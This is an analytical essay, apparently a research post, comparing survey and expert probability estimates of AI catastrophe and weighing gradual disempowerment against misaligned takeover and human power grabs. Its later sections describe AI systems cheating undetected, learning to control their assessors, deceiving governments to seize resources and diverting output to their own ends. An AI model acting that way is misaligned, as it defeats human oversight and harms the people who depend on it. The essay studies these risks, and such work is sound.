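for an event by 2031 from any AI-related cause. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Multiplying medians is crude, and the Delphi scale included intangible harms and perhaps losses that add up over several years. Still, the comparison suggests that expectations of mass death cannot account for much of the Delphi figure unless that panel was far more pessimistic.

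LEAP's cybercrime forecasts also show how ordinary losses could add up to a "catastrophic" financial total. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and even with slow AI progress, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. Five years of losses at the 2026 level would exceed $100 billion, though AI would be responsible for only some of that.

The LEAP question closest to a loss of popular influence concerned authoritarian government. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are already authoritarian on the index the panel used. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Forecasters who expected more cases argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

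That 25% is five times the 5% for a global catastrophe by 2050, and it has an earlier deadline. So the same experts can consider a political outcome that leaves people alive much more likely than one that kills a large part of humanity. But the 25% is not an estimate of structural catastrophe, because countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before, the forecast covers only a few states, and a leader who uses AI to seize power is personally responsible for the outcome.

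The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models. This did not meet the terms of the question, because the models had already been released. It shows that a government can act against the commercial interest of a leading company, although an export control may serve national rivalry as much as safety.

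### When a narrower question gets a higher answer

Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers came closer to measuring the risk of existential catastrophe, because it asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question gave the cause as future AI advances and 10% when it gave the cause as human inability to control advanced AI.

These answers are inconsistent. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet it received the higher estimate. Different participants answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, especially as people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%. The means were closer,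 at about 16% for the broader event and 19% for the narrower one.

A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often judge a specific story to be more probable than a general event that includes it. Respondents to the broad question may have overlooked loss of control or given it little weight until the wording drew their attention to it.

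This rules out estimating structural risk by subtracting the probability of catastrophe from loss of control from the probability of any AI catastrophe, which here would give minus 5%. The result also suggests that surveys that name misaligned AI but not gradual disempowerment will tend to understate the risk of gradual disempowerment. Describing gradual disempowerment in detail might raise its estimate just as much, even if respondents had learned nothing new about the danger.

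"Inability to control" could also describe a structural catastrophe, not just a misaligned takeover. People might be unable to control AI because it resists them, or because no company or country can switch its AI off without falling behind competitors that keep theirs running. Researchers who had the second case in mind would have included structural catastrophe in the answer that looks most like an estimate of misalignment.

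Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question to avoid prompting them with particular dangers. The answers can show which concerns come to mind first, but not how likely either route is, since a person may mention a danger because it is already happening and leave out one they consider more likely to end in catastrophe.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

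In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another with arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

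The tournament predates ChatGPT, so its figures are mainly of historical interest, and they do not separate structural catastrophe from misaligned takeover. But it defined catastrophe the same way as LEAP, so the two can be loosely compared. The tournament's experts gave 12% in 2022, while LEAP's experts in 2026 gave 10% for a world of rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. The lower figures do not show that experts have become less worried, because the groups were different and the earlier forecast did not assume any particular rate of progress.

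Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. They attribute the difference mainly to their more lenient threshold, but acknowledge that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists, who tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

The gap between experts and superforecasters seems to depend on the size of the disaster. In 2022, the experts' probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. In 2026, the superforecasters gave the higher probability for an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so they evidently accept that AI will cause serious harm. The two groups disagree about how far the harm would go before something stopped it, which is also the main uncertainty about the slow route.

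### The survey figures together

The figures below are medians, except the Delphi study's, which are means. The last column shows which rows have outcomes and deadlines similar enough to compare usefully. Only the Delphi rows compare different causes under one definition of catastrophe and one deadline, and that definition is the loosest here except for LEAP's question about 50 deaths. The first two rows from the AI researchers name different causes, but one cause includes the other.

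| Population | Outcome | Deadline | Figure | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics | 2030 | 16.6% | Other Delphi rows |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from power centralization | 2030 | 18.0% | Other Delphi rows |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI pursuing its own goals | 2030 | about 17% | Other Delphi rows |
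| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | None |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Tournament, same outcome |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% | LEAP, same outcome |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% | None |
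| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% | AI researchers, loss of control; safety researchers, loosely |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome from inability to control AI | None | 10% | AI researchers, AI advances |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | AI researchers, AI advances, loosely |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | None |

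## The view that competition adds a large risk even if AI is aligned

Some researchers think that most of the danger from AI would remain even if the alignment problem were solved. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the clearest estimates for this view in a 2024 blog post. He put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15% and split the other 85% between two kinds of extinction.

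### Critch's 35% and 50%

Critch estimates a probability of about 35% that humanity goes extinct through losing control of one of the first few AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work). He estimates an additional 50% probability of extinction through what he calls "industrial dehumanization", in which people keep control of the first AGI systems but hand the economy over to AI during the following years and eventually die out as a result.

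Critch's dates refer mainly to the point of no return. He places 80% of the loss-of-control risk, or 28 percentage points, before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He places 80% of the industrial risk, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He gives the 40 points as 44% when quoting the passage in a reply to a reader, but this error does not affect his 50% estimate for industrial risk or his total.

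The two figures can be added because Critch defined them not to overlap. He told a reader that any extinction following a loss-of-control event counts toward the 35%, even if automated industry contributes to it. The 50% covers only the remaining cases.

The 50% therefore leaves out every world in which people have already lost control, and so it understates how dangerous Critch thinks competition is. People escape the first danger in 65% of his cases, and industrial dehumanization follows in 50 of those 65:

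50% ÷ 65% ≈ 77%.

So Critch gives humanity less than a one-in-four chance of survival even if it keeps control of the first AGI systems. The table below applies the same 77% to other estimates of loss of control.

| Extinction from loss of control | Extinction from industrial dehumanization | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 77% |
| 10% | 69% | 79% |
| 35% (Critch) | 50% | 85% |
| 80% | 15% | 95% |

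On these assumptions, removing the loss-of-control risk would lower the total only from 85% to 77%. The structural figure rises as alignment improves, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to face the later danger. Someone who fears competition as much as Critch does could also give a low structural estimate because they expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe first. Trustworthy AI could itself change the 77%, lowering it by helping governments coordinate or raising it by encouraging companies to automate faster.

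### From automated industry to extinction

In Critch's scenario, companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain one another without people as workers or customers. From then on, harm to people no longer harms production. The automated economy keeps growing while the industries that serve people shrink, and Critch expects pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three to kill the people who are left. He gives no separate probabilities for these causes.

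This can happen without anyone planning it, but Critch thinks some people must accept it. He calls their attitude "successionism": they expect machines to replace humanity within their own lifetimes and are content with that. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the process and gain more and more power from it, until they too die and AI takes their place. An AI system that obeys such a person is aligned with its user, so making AI more obedient does not help.

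Critch bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he concludes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. That is thin evidence for a claim about the world economy. AI developers are not typical of the people who own land, command armies or write laws, and someone who seems indifferent to human extinction in conversation might still resist it in practice. One reader of the post objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The reader thought it would be harder to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it, and that AI could help with both over the years such a slow process would take.

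Another reader doubted that the industrial route would have time to finish. The reader argued that AI advanced enough to run every industry would also make very destructive technology available, and that somebody would probably use it, deliberately or by accident, before the economy had squeezed people out. Critch largely agreed about extinction within a decade, writing that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely reason. His 50% estimate depends on a longer period, in which people survive for many years after AGI arrives.

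Critch thinks the main way to prevent industrial dehumanization is for the whole world to permanently prioritise industries that serve people, such as healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment. Humanity would become a special interest group with enough influence to shape regulation in its favour. When a reader asked how people could keep that influence without economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they couldn't, so they must keep some of that power. The 15% is his estimate of the chance that they will keep it.

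### Why obedient AI does not end the competition

Critch's willing minority makes the scenario easier to believe, but others who hold this view reach a similar conclusion without it. Getting an AI system to do what its operator wants does not determine who the operator is or what the operator's rivals are doing.

The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore remains even if AI is aligned. If a manager's obedient AI recommends dismissing the staff and the manager refuses, a competitor with an equally obedient AI can still follow the same advice. Everyone involved may understand the situation and choose sensibly, so engineers have no fault to fix. Technical advances that make AI more capable or dependable increase the pressure, because they make humans look worse by comparison.

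In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline scenario if AI is aligned to its users and developers and every more dramatic disaster is avoided. He thinks people are unlikely to survive it for long, and he knows of no good solution. He gives no probabilities, and his judgment that survival is unlikely applies only to worlds that have already avoided the faster dangers.

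David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, applies the same reasoning to governments. He used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested models for alignment. He made his case in August 2025 in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

Duvenaud argues that once states no longer need their citizens to work and fight, people can improve their position only by demanding a larger share of what AI produces. Most people today have jobs, so they cannot spend all day blocking roads in protest. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population were free to do so, a state that tolerated as much disruption as it does now would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict civil liberties, and those that hesitated would be at a disadvantage. Voters could keep electing politicians who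 promised to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, but those politicians would have no workable way to slow automation.

Wiblin pointed out a tension in this argument, since people would be losing political power just when they were most able to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed and said that this ability would be the reason for the crackdown. But a movement strong enough to bring down a state is also strong enough to bargain with it. It is unclear whether governments would respond with repression or concessions, and competition between states would not determine this by itself.

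Wiblin also objected that if people own all the AI systems, the profits belong to them and they should end up richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but missed most of the new wealth. He also mentioned kings who once had absolute power and became figureheads. In his scenario, people nominally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but they don't run or understand it, and others may stop respecting their claim to it.

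Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper, and people might live in luxury for a long time before the danger begins. It begins when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce. An acre that supports a few people could then be used to run millions of virtual minds, and keeping it for people would start to look selfish.

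He called the loss of property rights one of the fuzzier parts of the story and said that people might well keep a small share of the wealth forever. A small share could be enough, because if the economy grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. People would be in danger only if they lost nearly all of their claims, or if land and energy became so expensive that even rich people could not buy enough of them.

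### What Duvenaud's 70 to 80% covers

Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of a bad outcome between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gave only a total, a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, and did not say how much of it came from gradual disempowerment. He defined doom as a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people might still exist in some form, such as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

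Duvenaud's other remarks suggest that misalignment accounts for a good deal of his 70–80%. He said the single most likely future is that gradual disempowerment gets some way along and then people fail at alignment, or some much faster takeover happens. His estimate therefore covers both gradual disempowerment and misalignment, and can't be compared with Critch's 50%. It is only loosely comparable even with Critch's total of 85%, because Duvenaud's threshold is lower and his deadline is fifty years later. These differences make Critch more pessimistic relative to Duvenaud than the small gap between their totals suggests.

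Duvenaud's number is so high mainly because he thinks avoiding doom would require something that has never happened. He argues that, by default, every kind of animal has had to evolve into something morally alien to it or die out. He expects competition to replace people in the same way with beings that care mostly about growth.

Wiblin then asked how far the figure would fall if Duvenaud regarded a dynamic future full of intelligent beings as good, even if he did not find what they did beautiful. Duvenaud said it would fall to about 5–10%, his probability that a stable dominant power gets its values mostly wrong. Both answers use the same forecast, that competition will probably win, so most of the 70–80% comes from his judgement that this would be terrible, partly because he and his family would probably be dead. Someone who shared his forecast but welcomed AI successors could put the risk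 at about a tenth of his figure.

The gap between the two answers is not an estimate of the structural route either, because an outcome in which misaligned AI systems seized control and kept competing and growing could also count as competition flourishing.

### Rankings without probabilities

Other people put gradual disempowerment first without giving it a probability. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve evaluates the role of robots in the workplace, told CBS that it was at the very top of Chooi's list, according to Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. Chooi added that many people feel powerless because a solution would take great effort from all of society, which is a reason to think the problem is hard to solve.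 These statements don't imply a particular probability, since a person could rank the risk first while giving it either 60% or 2%.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reaches a similar ranking from a much more optimistic starting point. Skorburg argues that any takeover would need AI systems reliable enough to carry out a long plan against opposition, and that today's systems are far more capable than they are reliable. If a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, it will succeed four times in a row only 41% of the time. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt but only 29% of the time on five attempts in a row. Companies respond by limiting how much AI does without human involvement. In a study Skorburg cites, 68% of deployed AI agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

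Skorburg thinks the same weakness makes the slow route more likely, because organisations will make AI reliable mostly by rebuilding human work around it. The driverless taxi company Waymo, for example, began in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and predictable weather, where its cars were reliable enough to gather the data they needed to improve. Once offices and public services have been rebuilt to suit AI, going back is difficult. Skorburg considers such handovers the most plausible and lasting existential risk but thinks extinction is very unlikely.

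The ranking could change as reliability improves. Skorburg accepts that the gap will not stay open forever, and closing it would both weaken the protection against takeover and encourage more handovers. Competition plays a smaller part in this argument than in Critch's or Duvenaud's, since an organisation might rebuild itself around AI simply because that works better. Skorburg and Critch agree that the slow route is the larger danger but differ enormously on how likely extinction is. One reader of Critch's post took a position between them, seeing no strong reason to rank near-term loss of control above the slow route but giving lower probabilities than Critch.

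### Does constant pressure mean a high probability?

A pressure that never lets up can produce a large total risk from a small yearly one. If the chance of an irreversible loss is h in each year, the chance that it happens within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With h at 2%, the total over 75 years is 78%, close to Duvenaud's figure for all kinds of doom. With h at 0.2%, it is only 14%, although the pressure lasts just as long. The total also depends on whether h stays constant. If h started at 2% and halved every ten years as people learned to resist, the total over 75 years would be about 33%, and later years would add almost nothing.

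Critch's estimate depends more on how fast the risk builds up than on how long it lasts. He expects 40 percentage points of industrial risk to become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040. At most 72% of his possible worlds are still safe from loss of control in that period, so the risk in those worlds is roughly 8% a year, about four times the rate needed to reach Duvenaud's total by 2100.

The rate could fall or rise over time. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and to respond with the help of powerful AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder over time. Duvenaud's long comfortable period would make this worse, because people would have little reason for alarm while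 they still had the power to act.

Societies can also resist a lasting pressure for a long time. Factory owners have always been able to save money by employing children, yet many countries have kept most children out of factories for generations. Duvenaud could reply that these countries needed educated citizens, so child labour laws served their competitive interests. If that is right, the example supports him. But some rules survive mainly because voters care about them, and his argument holds only if nearly all such rules fail once people are no longer useful.

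Critch's estimate depends mostly on the majority failing to stop a minority that is willing to drop every protection for people. How likely that failure is depends heavily on how much keeping those protections slows economic growth. Suppose the minority starts with 5% of the world economy. If it grows 3% a year relative to everyone else, it needs about 100 years to catch up. At 30% a year, it needs about 11. Critch's dates require something like the faster rate, and a majority that doesn't use its initial 19 to 1 advantage to impose sanctions, withhold computer chips or use force.

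Neither Critch nor Duvenaud measures that cost. Critch concluded around 2016 that researchers would neglect risks involving many AI systems because they are harder to turn into specific questions that evidence could answer. Duvenaud described his own analysis as amateur and invited historians, economists and sociologists to do better. The argument that aligned AI leaves competition in place is strong, and it justifies a separate estimate for the structural route. It does not show whether that estimate should be 5% or 50%, which depends on how much it would cost to protect people and how many governments would accept that cost.

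## The view that the slow route mostly depends on misalignment or human power grabs

Some researchers accept that competition will push most people out of work and politics, but give gradual disempowerment almost no probability of its own. They expect the process to end with either misaligned AI or a few people in control, outcomes they already estimate separately. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, makes the fullest case for this view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

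Davidson looked for a scenario that does not depend crucially on misalignment, disempowers everyone instead of leaving a few people in charge, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. He found none that met all three conditions. He thinks there are coherent stories in which all humans lose power even though engineers have solved alignment, but he guesses they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

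Davidson gives no absolute figures. If someone puts the probability of a misalignment catastrophe at 40%, a tenfold gap would imply about 4% for the separate category, compared with Critch's 50%. Davidson's guess comes from rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, so the factor of ten is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Who gets the income

Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages, but he concludes that wealth would become very concentrated among humans rather than pass to AI systems. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners need not understand the new economy, because superhuman AI can invest for them. If AI systems do earn wages, people can quickly build more computers and run more copies, and competition between the copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. The AI systems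 would then have little to save, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people who live off capital depend more on the state. Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That is a good reason to think a political failure would do more damage in a world without wages, but it doesn't show that such a failure is likely.

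The same co-author pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. Another commenter noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favour the humans who have access. This supports Davidson's view, since wealth would end up with a minority of people rather than with no one.

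His claim about AI wages is weaker. Competition also pushes down companies' profits, yet some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and build lasting advantages. AI systems might do the same. They might also mix running a business with pursuing their own ends, so that what looks like investment is really consumption that no government taxes. Davidson called this a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer, which could happen even if they earned no wages.

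### Culture and the state

Davidson argues that even if AI produces most culture, people with money will still choose what to consume. Some will fall for AI products that exploit their weaknesses, but they will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

Kulveit thinks it gets the direction of influence wrong, because culture largely determines what consumers want. For example, he says people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power can influence what Elon Musk thinks through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners often care more about revenue than about how their products affect the audience. A co-author noted that people already make clickbait for money, and that the AI systems making it in future may belong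 to a company whose shareholders never look at it.

Davidson accepts much of the argument about the state, and agrees that power may drift towards officials, executives and owners without anyone staging a coup. But he finds it hard to see how the same process could disempower those people too. Perhaps dozens of people control the few leading states and AI companies. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues never explain concretely how someone like Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the head of an AI company would lose power to a process that all of them could see happening.

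Kulveit doubts that dozens of people control these institutions even now. He argues that a president or chief executive often serves the organisation more than they control it, and that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say over the taxes or how the government spends the money. Another commenter objected that English and French kings lost their power through rebellion and execution, or the threat of them, which resembles a takeover more than a gradual loss of power.

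Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight that. If they serve the state as an institution, he expects officials to end up approving decisions that no human really makes. Davidson asked why those officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, or why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people.

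### Would aligned advisers prevent the loss?

Davidson's case rests mainly on this last question. If alignment works, powerful people can have truthful, superhuman assistants that would warn them that their course leads to disaster and suggest ways out. Few people would need to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a rival who cheats, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson doesn't regard handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself, since well-aligned AI might protect people's interests better than they could themselves.

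But leaders who all see the danger may still race if they expect their rivals to. Davidson himself describes how an agreement between two countries could fail. Each would want its own AI to check that the other's AI will keep the deal, which could mean inspecting all the training data and code. But neither would give that access to a foreign AI it had not yet checked. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that even when cooperation benefits everybody, there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains, and the parties may quarrel over them.

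Some leaders may not want to stop. The co-author imagined people accepting a deal to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleases. The more people accept such deals, the harder it becomes for anyone else to refuse, because even those who care about the distant future must remain competitive until then. Davidson thought this story still involved misalignment, because with an aligned AI the owner could leave everything to a system that represents human interests. His answer works if that AI is as competitive as the alternatives. But if it costs more or grows more slowly, an impatient owner could knowingly choose one that represents human interests less well.

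People may also ignore good advice or fail to ask for it. The researcher Steve Byrnes has suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that does what unwise people want does not make them wise. Hugo Chávez, former president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls and heard that they would harm the country. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials blocked testing, a choice that Byrnes thinks nobody would have defended if asked directly. He suspects that they asked about standard procedures and how to avoid blame, and officials with AI assistants could ask the same things. Byrnes was unsure how far this undermines the case for aligned advisers, and he gave arguments on both sides.

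Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people could keep power without being wise or cooperating much. In a discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, he argued that shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power, so they will ask whether a proposed change would make them lose it. Each could also have an AI representative that copies whatever strategy is working for everyone else. People who start with a share of the world's wealth should then roughly keep that share, as long as they save. Another commenter reasoned that if only 1% of people took good advice, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but would not vanish.

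Byrnes replied that this is not enough when safety depends on nearly everyone taking part. If half of all decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to maintain oversight of AI and the other half refuse, the race to drop oversight continues.

Greenblatt identified a more basic disagreement over whether staying in charge sets people back once or continually. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources. One hands everything to AI, while the other keeps humans in control and loses a fifth of its resources as a result. If both then grow at the same rate, the second group's share of the total falls from 50% to about 44% and stays there. If the second group instead loses nothing at the start but grows 25% a year while the first grows 30%, its share falls to 12% after 50 years and 2% after 100. Neither side has measured the setback, but Greenblatt expects something like the one-off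 kind. His opponents expect it to continue, because checking an AI takes time and people willing to skip the checks will move faster.

### Whose side the adviser is on

The argument about advisers also depends on people being able to get an AI that is loyal to them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in a mid-2026 interview with Greenblatt (Dwarkesh, in *Ryan Greenblatt*). Once AI has replaced most work, people will rely on AI advice to manage their capital, vote and understand events. But Patel thinks the document that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models describes something closer to a contractor with a conscience than a lawyer who puts the client first. He also noted that Anthropic's staff had its Mythos model in February 2026, months before the public did. A company or government with earlier access to better advice could foresee its own loss of power while everyone else found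 out too late.

Greenblatt would prefer AI that represents its user, within limits, and he noted that OpenAI's public approach is closer to this. But he also sees a serious danger in such AI, because rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, delay or tell the press. A government staffed by perfectly obedient AI would lose that check. He also suspects that restrictions on what AI will do would bind ordinary users while the most powerful actors ignored them. So the loyalty that helps an AI protect people from gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier, which is one reason to expect concentrated power if alignment succeeds.

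### How much misalignment the slow route needs

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. By the ordinary definition, Kulveit says, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with such AI, but concedes that it could not if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on full reflection. Davidson accepts the ordinary definition but still disagrees. He says that if AI met it, he would worry about gradual disempowerment much less than he now worries about power-seeking AI.

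Davidson takes one version of the slow route more seriously, in which AI is persistently somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, much as in Christiano's "whimper". Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. To keep up, they use systems that divert more than 99% of their output to the systems' own pointless ends and leave people the rest. Those who object invest cautiously, and their share of the economy shrinks.

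He found this more convincing than he had expected but doubts that such a halfway state would last. Society could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would improve the next generation, which would do still better work. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would be the familiar one, power-seeking AI. The halfway state would last only if alignment stayed hard despite this effort, or if companies had the solution and didn't use it.

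One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks making AI safe will reduce its performance so much that competition will keep companies from adopting methods that would work. Davidson would call the result misalignment, while the co-author would say competition caused it, even if they agreed about everything that happened.

### Concentrated power, and a higher risk of takeover

Critics raised similar doubts when Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper online. One thought the mechanisms were real but were more likely to concentrate power in the hands of humans or plainly misaligned AI. The critic argued that some people should stay in control as long as developers can stop their AI from lying or tampering with measurements if they want to, society gives AI no strong rights, above all to property, until people are confident that it shares human values, and no war breaks out that could destroy humanity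 or consume everything.

The critic was not sure these conditions would hold, and gave perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme against them. But the critic thought losing any one of the conditions would be disastrous for many reasons besides gradual disempowerment, so researchers should protect them directly. The critic also asked for a story, even a caricature, in which wealthy shareholders lose their purchasing power and no politician wins an election by pointing out that people are starving while the country builds gold statues to AI.

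One of the paper's authors mostly agreed about the conditions but could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of them failed completely. The author expected the limits on AI rights to fail first. They also thought the paper had said too little about takeover, and they were interested in gradual disempowerment in large part because they believed it makes takeover more likely, as races between developers do, but in a more general way. A society that has already handed its factories, ministries and armed forces to AI is less able to resist a takeover. On this view, estimates of misaligned takeover would include some of the harm from gradual disempowerment, and a small separate figure for gradual disempowerment would understate its importance.

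Another commenter on the paper gave about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, and 10% to direct takeover after countermeasures. That appears to reverse Davidson's ranking, but he treats concentration of power as a separate danger. He could accept the 40%, attribute nearly all of it to rule by a few people, and still think it very unlikely that everyone would lose power.

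### Estimates that put takeover first

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He gave this figure in a discussion of the 2026 summit survey. His estimate is higher than the survey's median of 25%, even though the median covers all causes through 2100.

Greenblatt puts the probability of misaligned takeover at around 40%. He gave that figure, with no deadline, in a reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which appeared on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). When Patel later asked him for the probability of takeover by 2040, Greenblatt said "maybe around 35 or 40%". The similar answers suggest that he places most of the danger before 2040, although both are round numbers and he may have changed his mind in between.

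He expects AI to automate AI research soon, compressing four or five years of progress into one. Current safety methods would then have to work on systems far more capable than humans, whose actions people might not understand even after investigating them. In one of his scenarios, developers correct only the cheating they notice, which rewards AI systems for cheating undetected. The systems eventually learn that the surest way to score well is to control the people who assess them. He also said that many arguments about takeover are complicated and hard to settle, and that he may be wrong about much of this. The usual complaint that the slow route is too vague to estimate therefore partly applies to these figures too.

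Competition affects them too. Greenblatt would lower his estimate from 40% to perhaps 20% if Anthropic led its rivals by three months, and substantially further if it had a lead of two or three years and used it well for safety. Some of the difference may reflect his view of Anthropic compared with other companies. But a long lead helps because it reduces the pressure to hurry, so his 40% already includes a good deal of risk that Critch or Kulveit would attribute to competition.

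### What the other 60% contains

A reader of Greenblatt's reply to Amodei disputed that his 40% estimate leaves a 60% chance that humanity keeps control. The reader cited Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours to point out that people might keep their property rights but only a tiny share of the wealth, and asked whether humanity would be left with "a few 'server racks' or with galaxies". They put extinction at 15–30% and thought permanent disempowerment made up perhaps 90% of the rest, which makes the overall chance of permanent disempowerment 63–77%.

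Greenblatt answered that his definition of takeover includes any case in which AI systems gain most of their resources illegitimately, even without violence, for example by capturing governments through carefully planned deception. It excludes cases in which misaligned systems end up owning everything through trade. If such cases are common, they fall within his 60%. He thinks they are possible but too unlikely to change what he tells people. He also thinks that without a takeover, humans will probably not lose power to AI unless they choose it as their successor.

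The reader was not satisfied, because highly capable AI could make almost any transfer of wealth look legitimate, and preferred to judge by what people end up with. By that test, a future in which everyone lives comfortably for as long as they like could count as a catastrophe if AI held nearly all the stars. Another commenter would not call it tragic if humanity had only a tenth of the galaxy. The choice of standard explains much of the gap between a small remainder and one of 63–77%. The rest comes from a real disagreement over whether AI would leave people even that much.

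### What each side expects if alignment works

Both sides expect most people to lose their wages and much of their political influence even if AI does what its owners want. They disagree about what happens to the people at the top, so someone who owns no shares and holds no office might not notice much difference between the two forecasts.

If Davidson and Greenblatt are right, identifiable humans will still decide what goals the economy serves decades after AI has taken over the work. Their combined share of its resources may drop at first but should then level off. A change should usually fail when advisers warn a president or large shareholder that it would leave that person powerless. Keeping humans in charge should also get easier as AI gets better at checking other AI.

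Kulveit and his co-authors would expect the same people to keep their titles and bank accounts while losing the ability to change course. Leaders would set the warnings aside because a rival had already gone ahead or because the loss would come after their lifetimes. The human share of resources would keep falling, and insisting on human decisions would become a greater disadvantage as AI became faster.

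Some evidence on this should appear long before anyone permanently loses power. Researchers can compare companies and ministries that keep human approval for major decisions with those that drop it. The performance gap between them should narrow if the slow route mostly depends on misalignment or human power grabs, and widen if competition alone can cause it.

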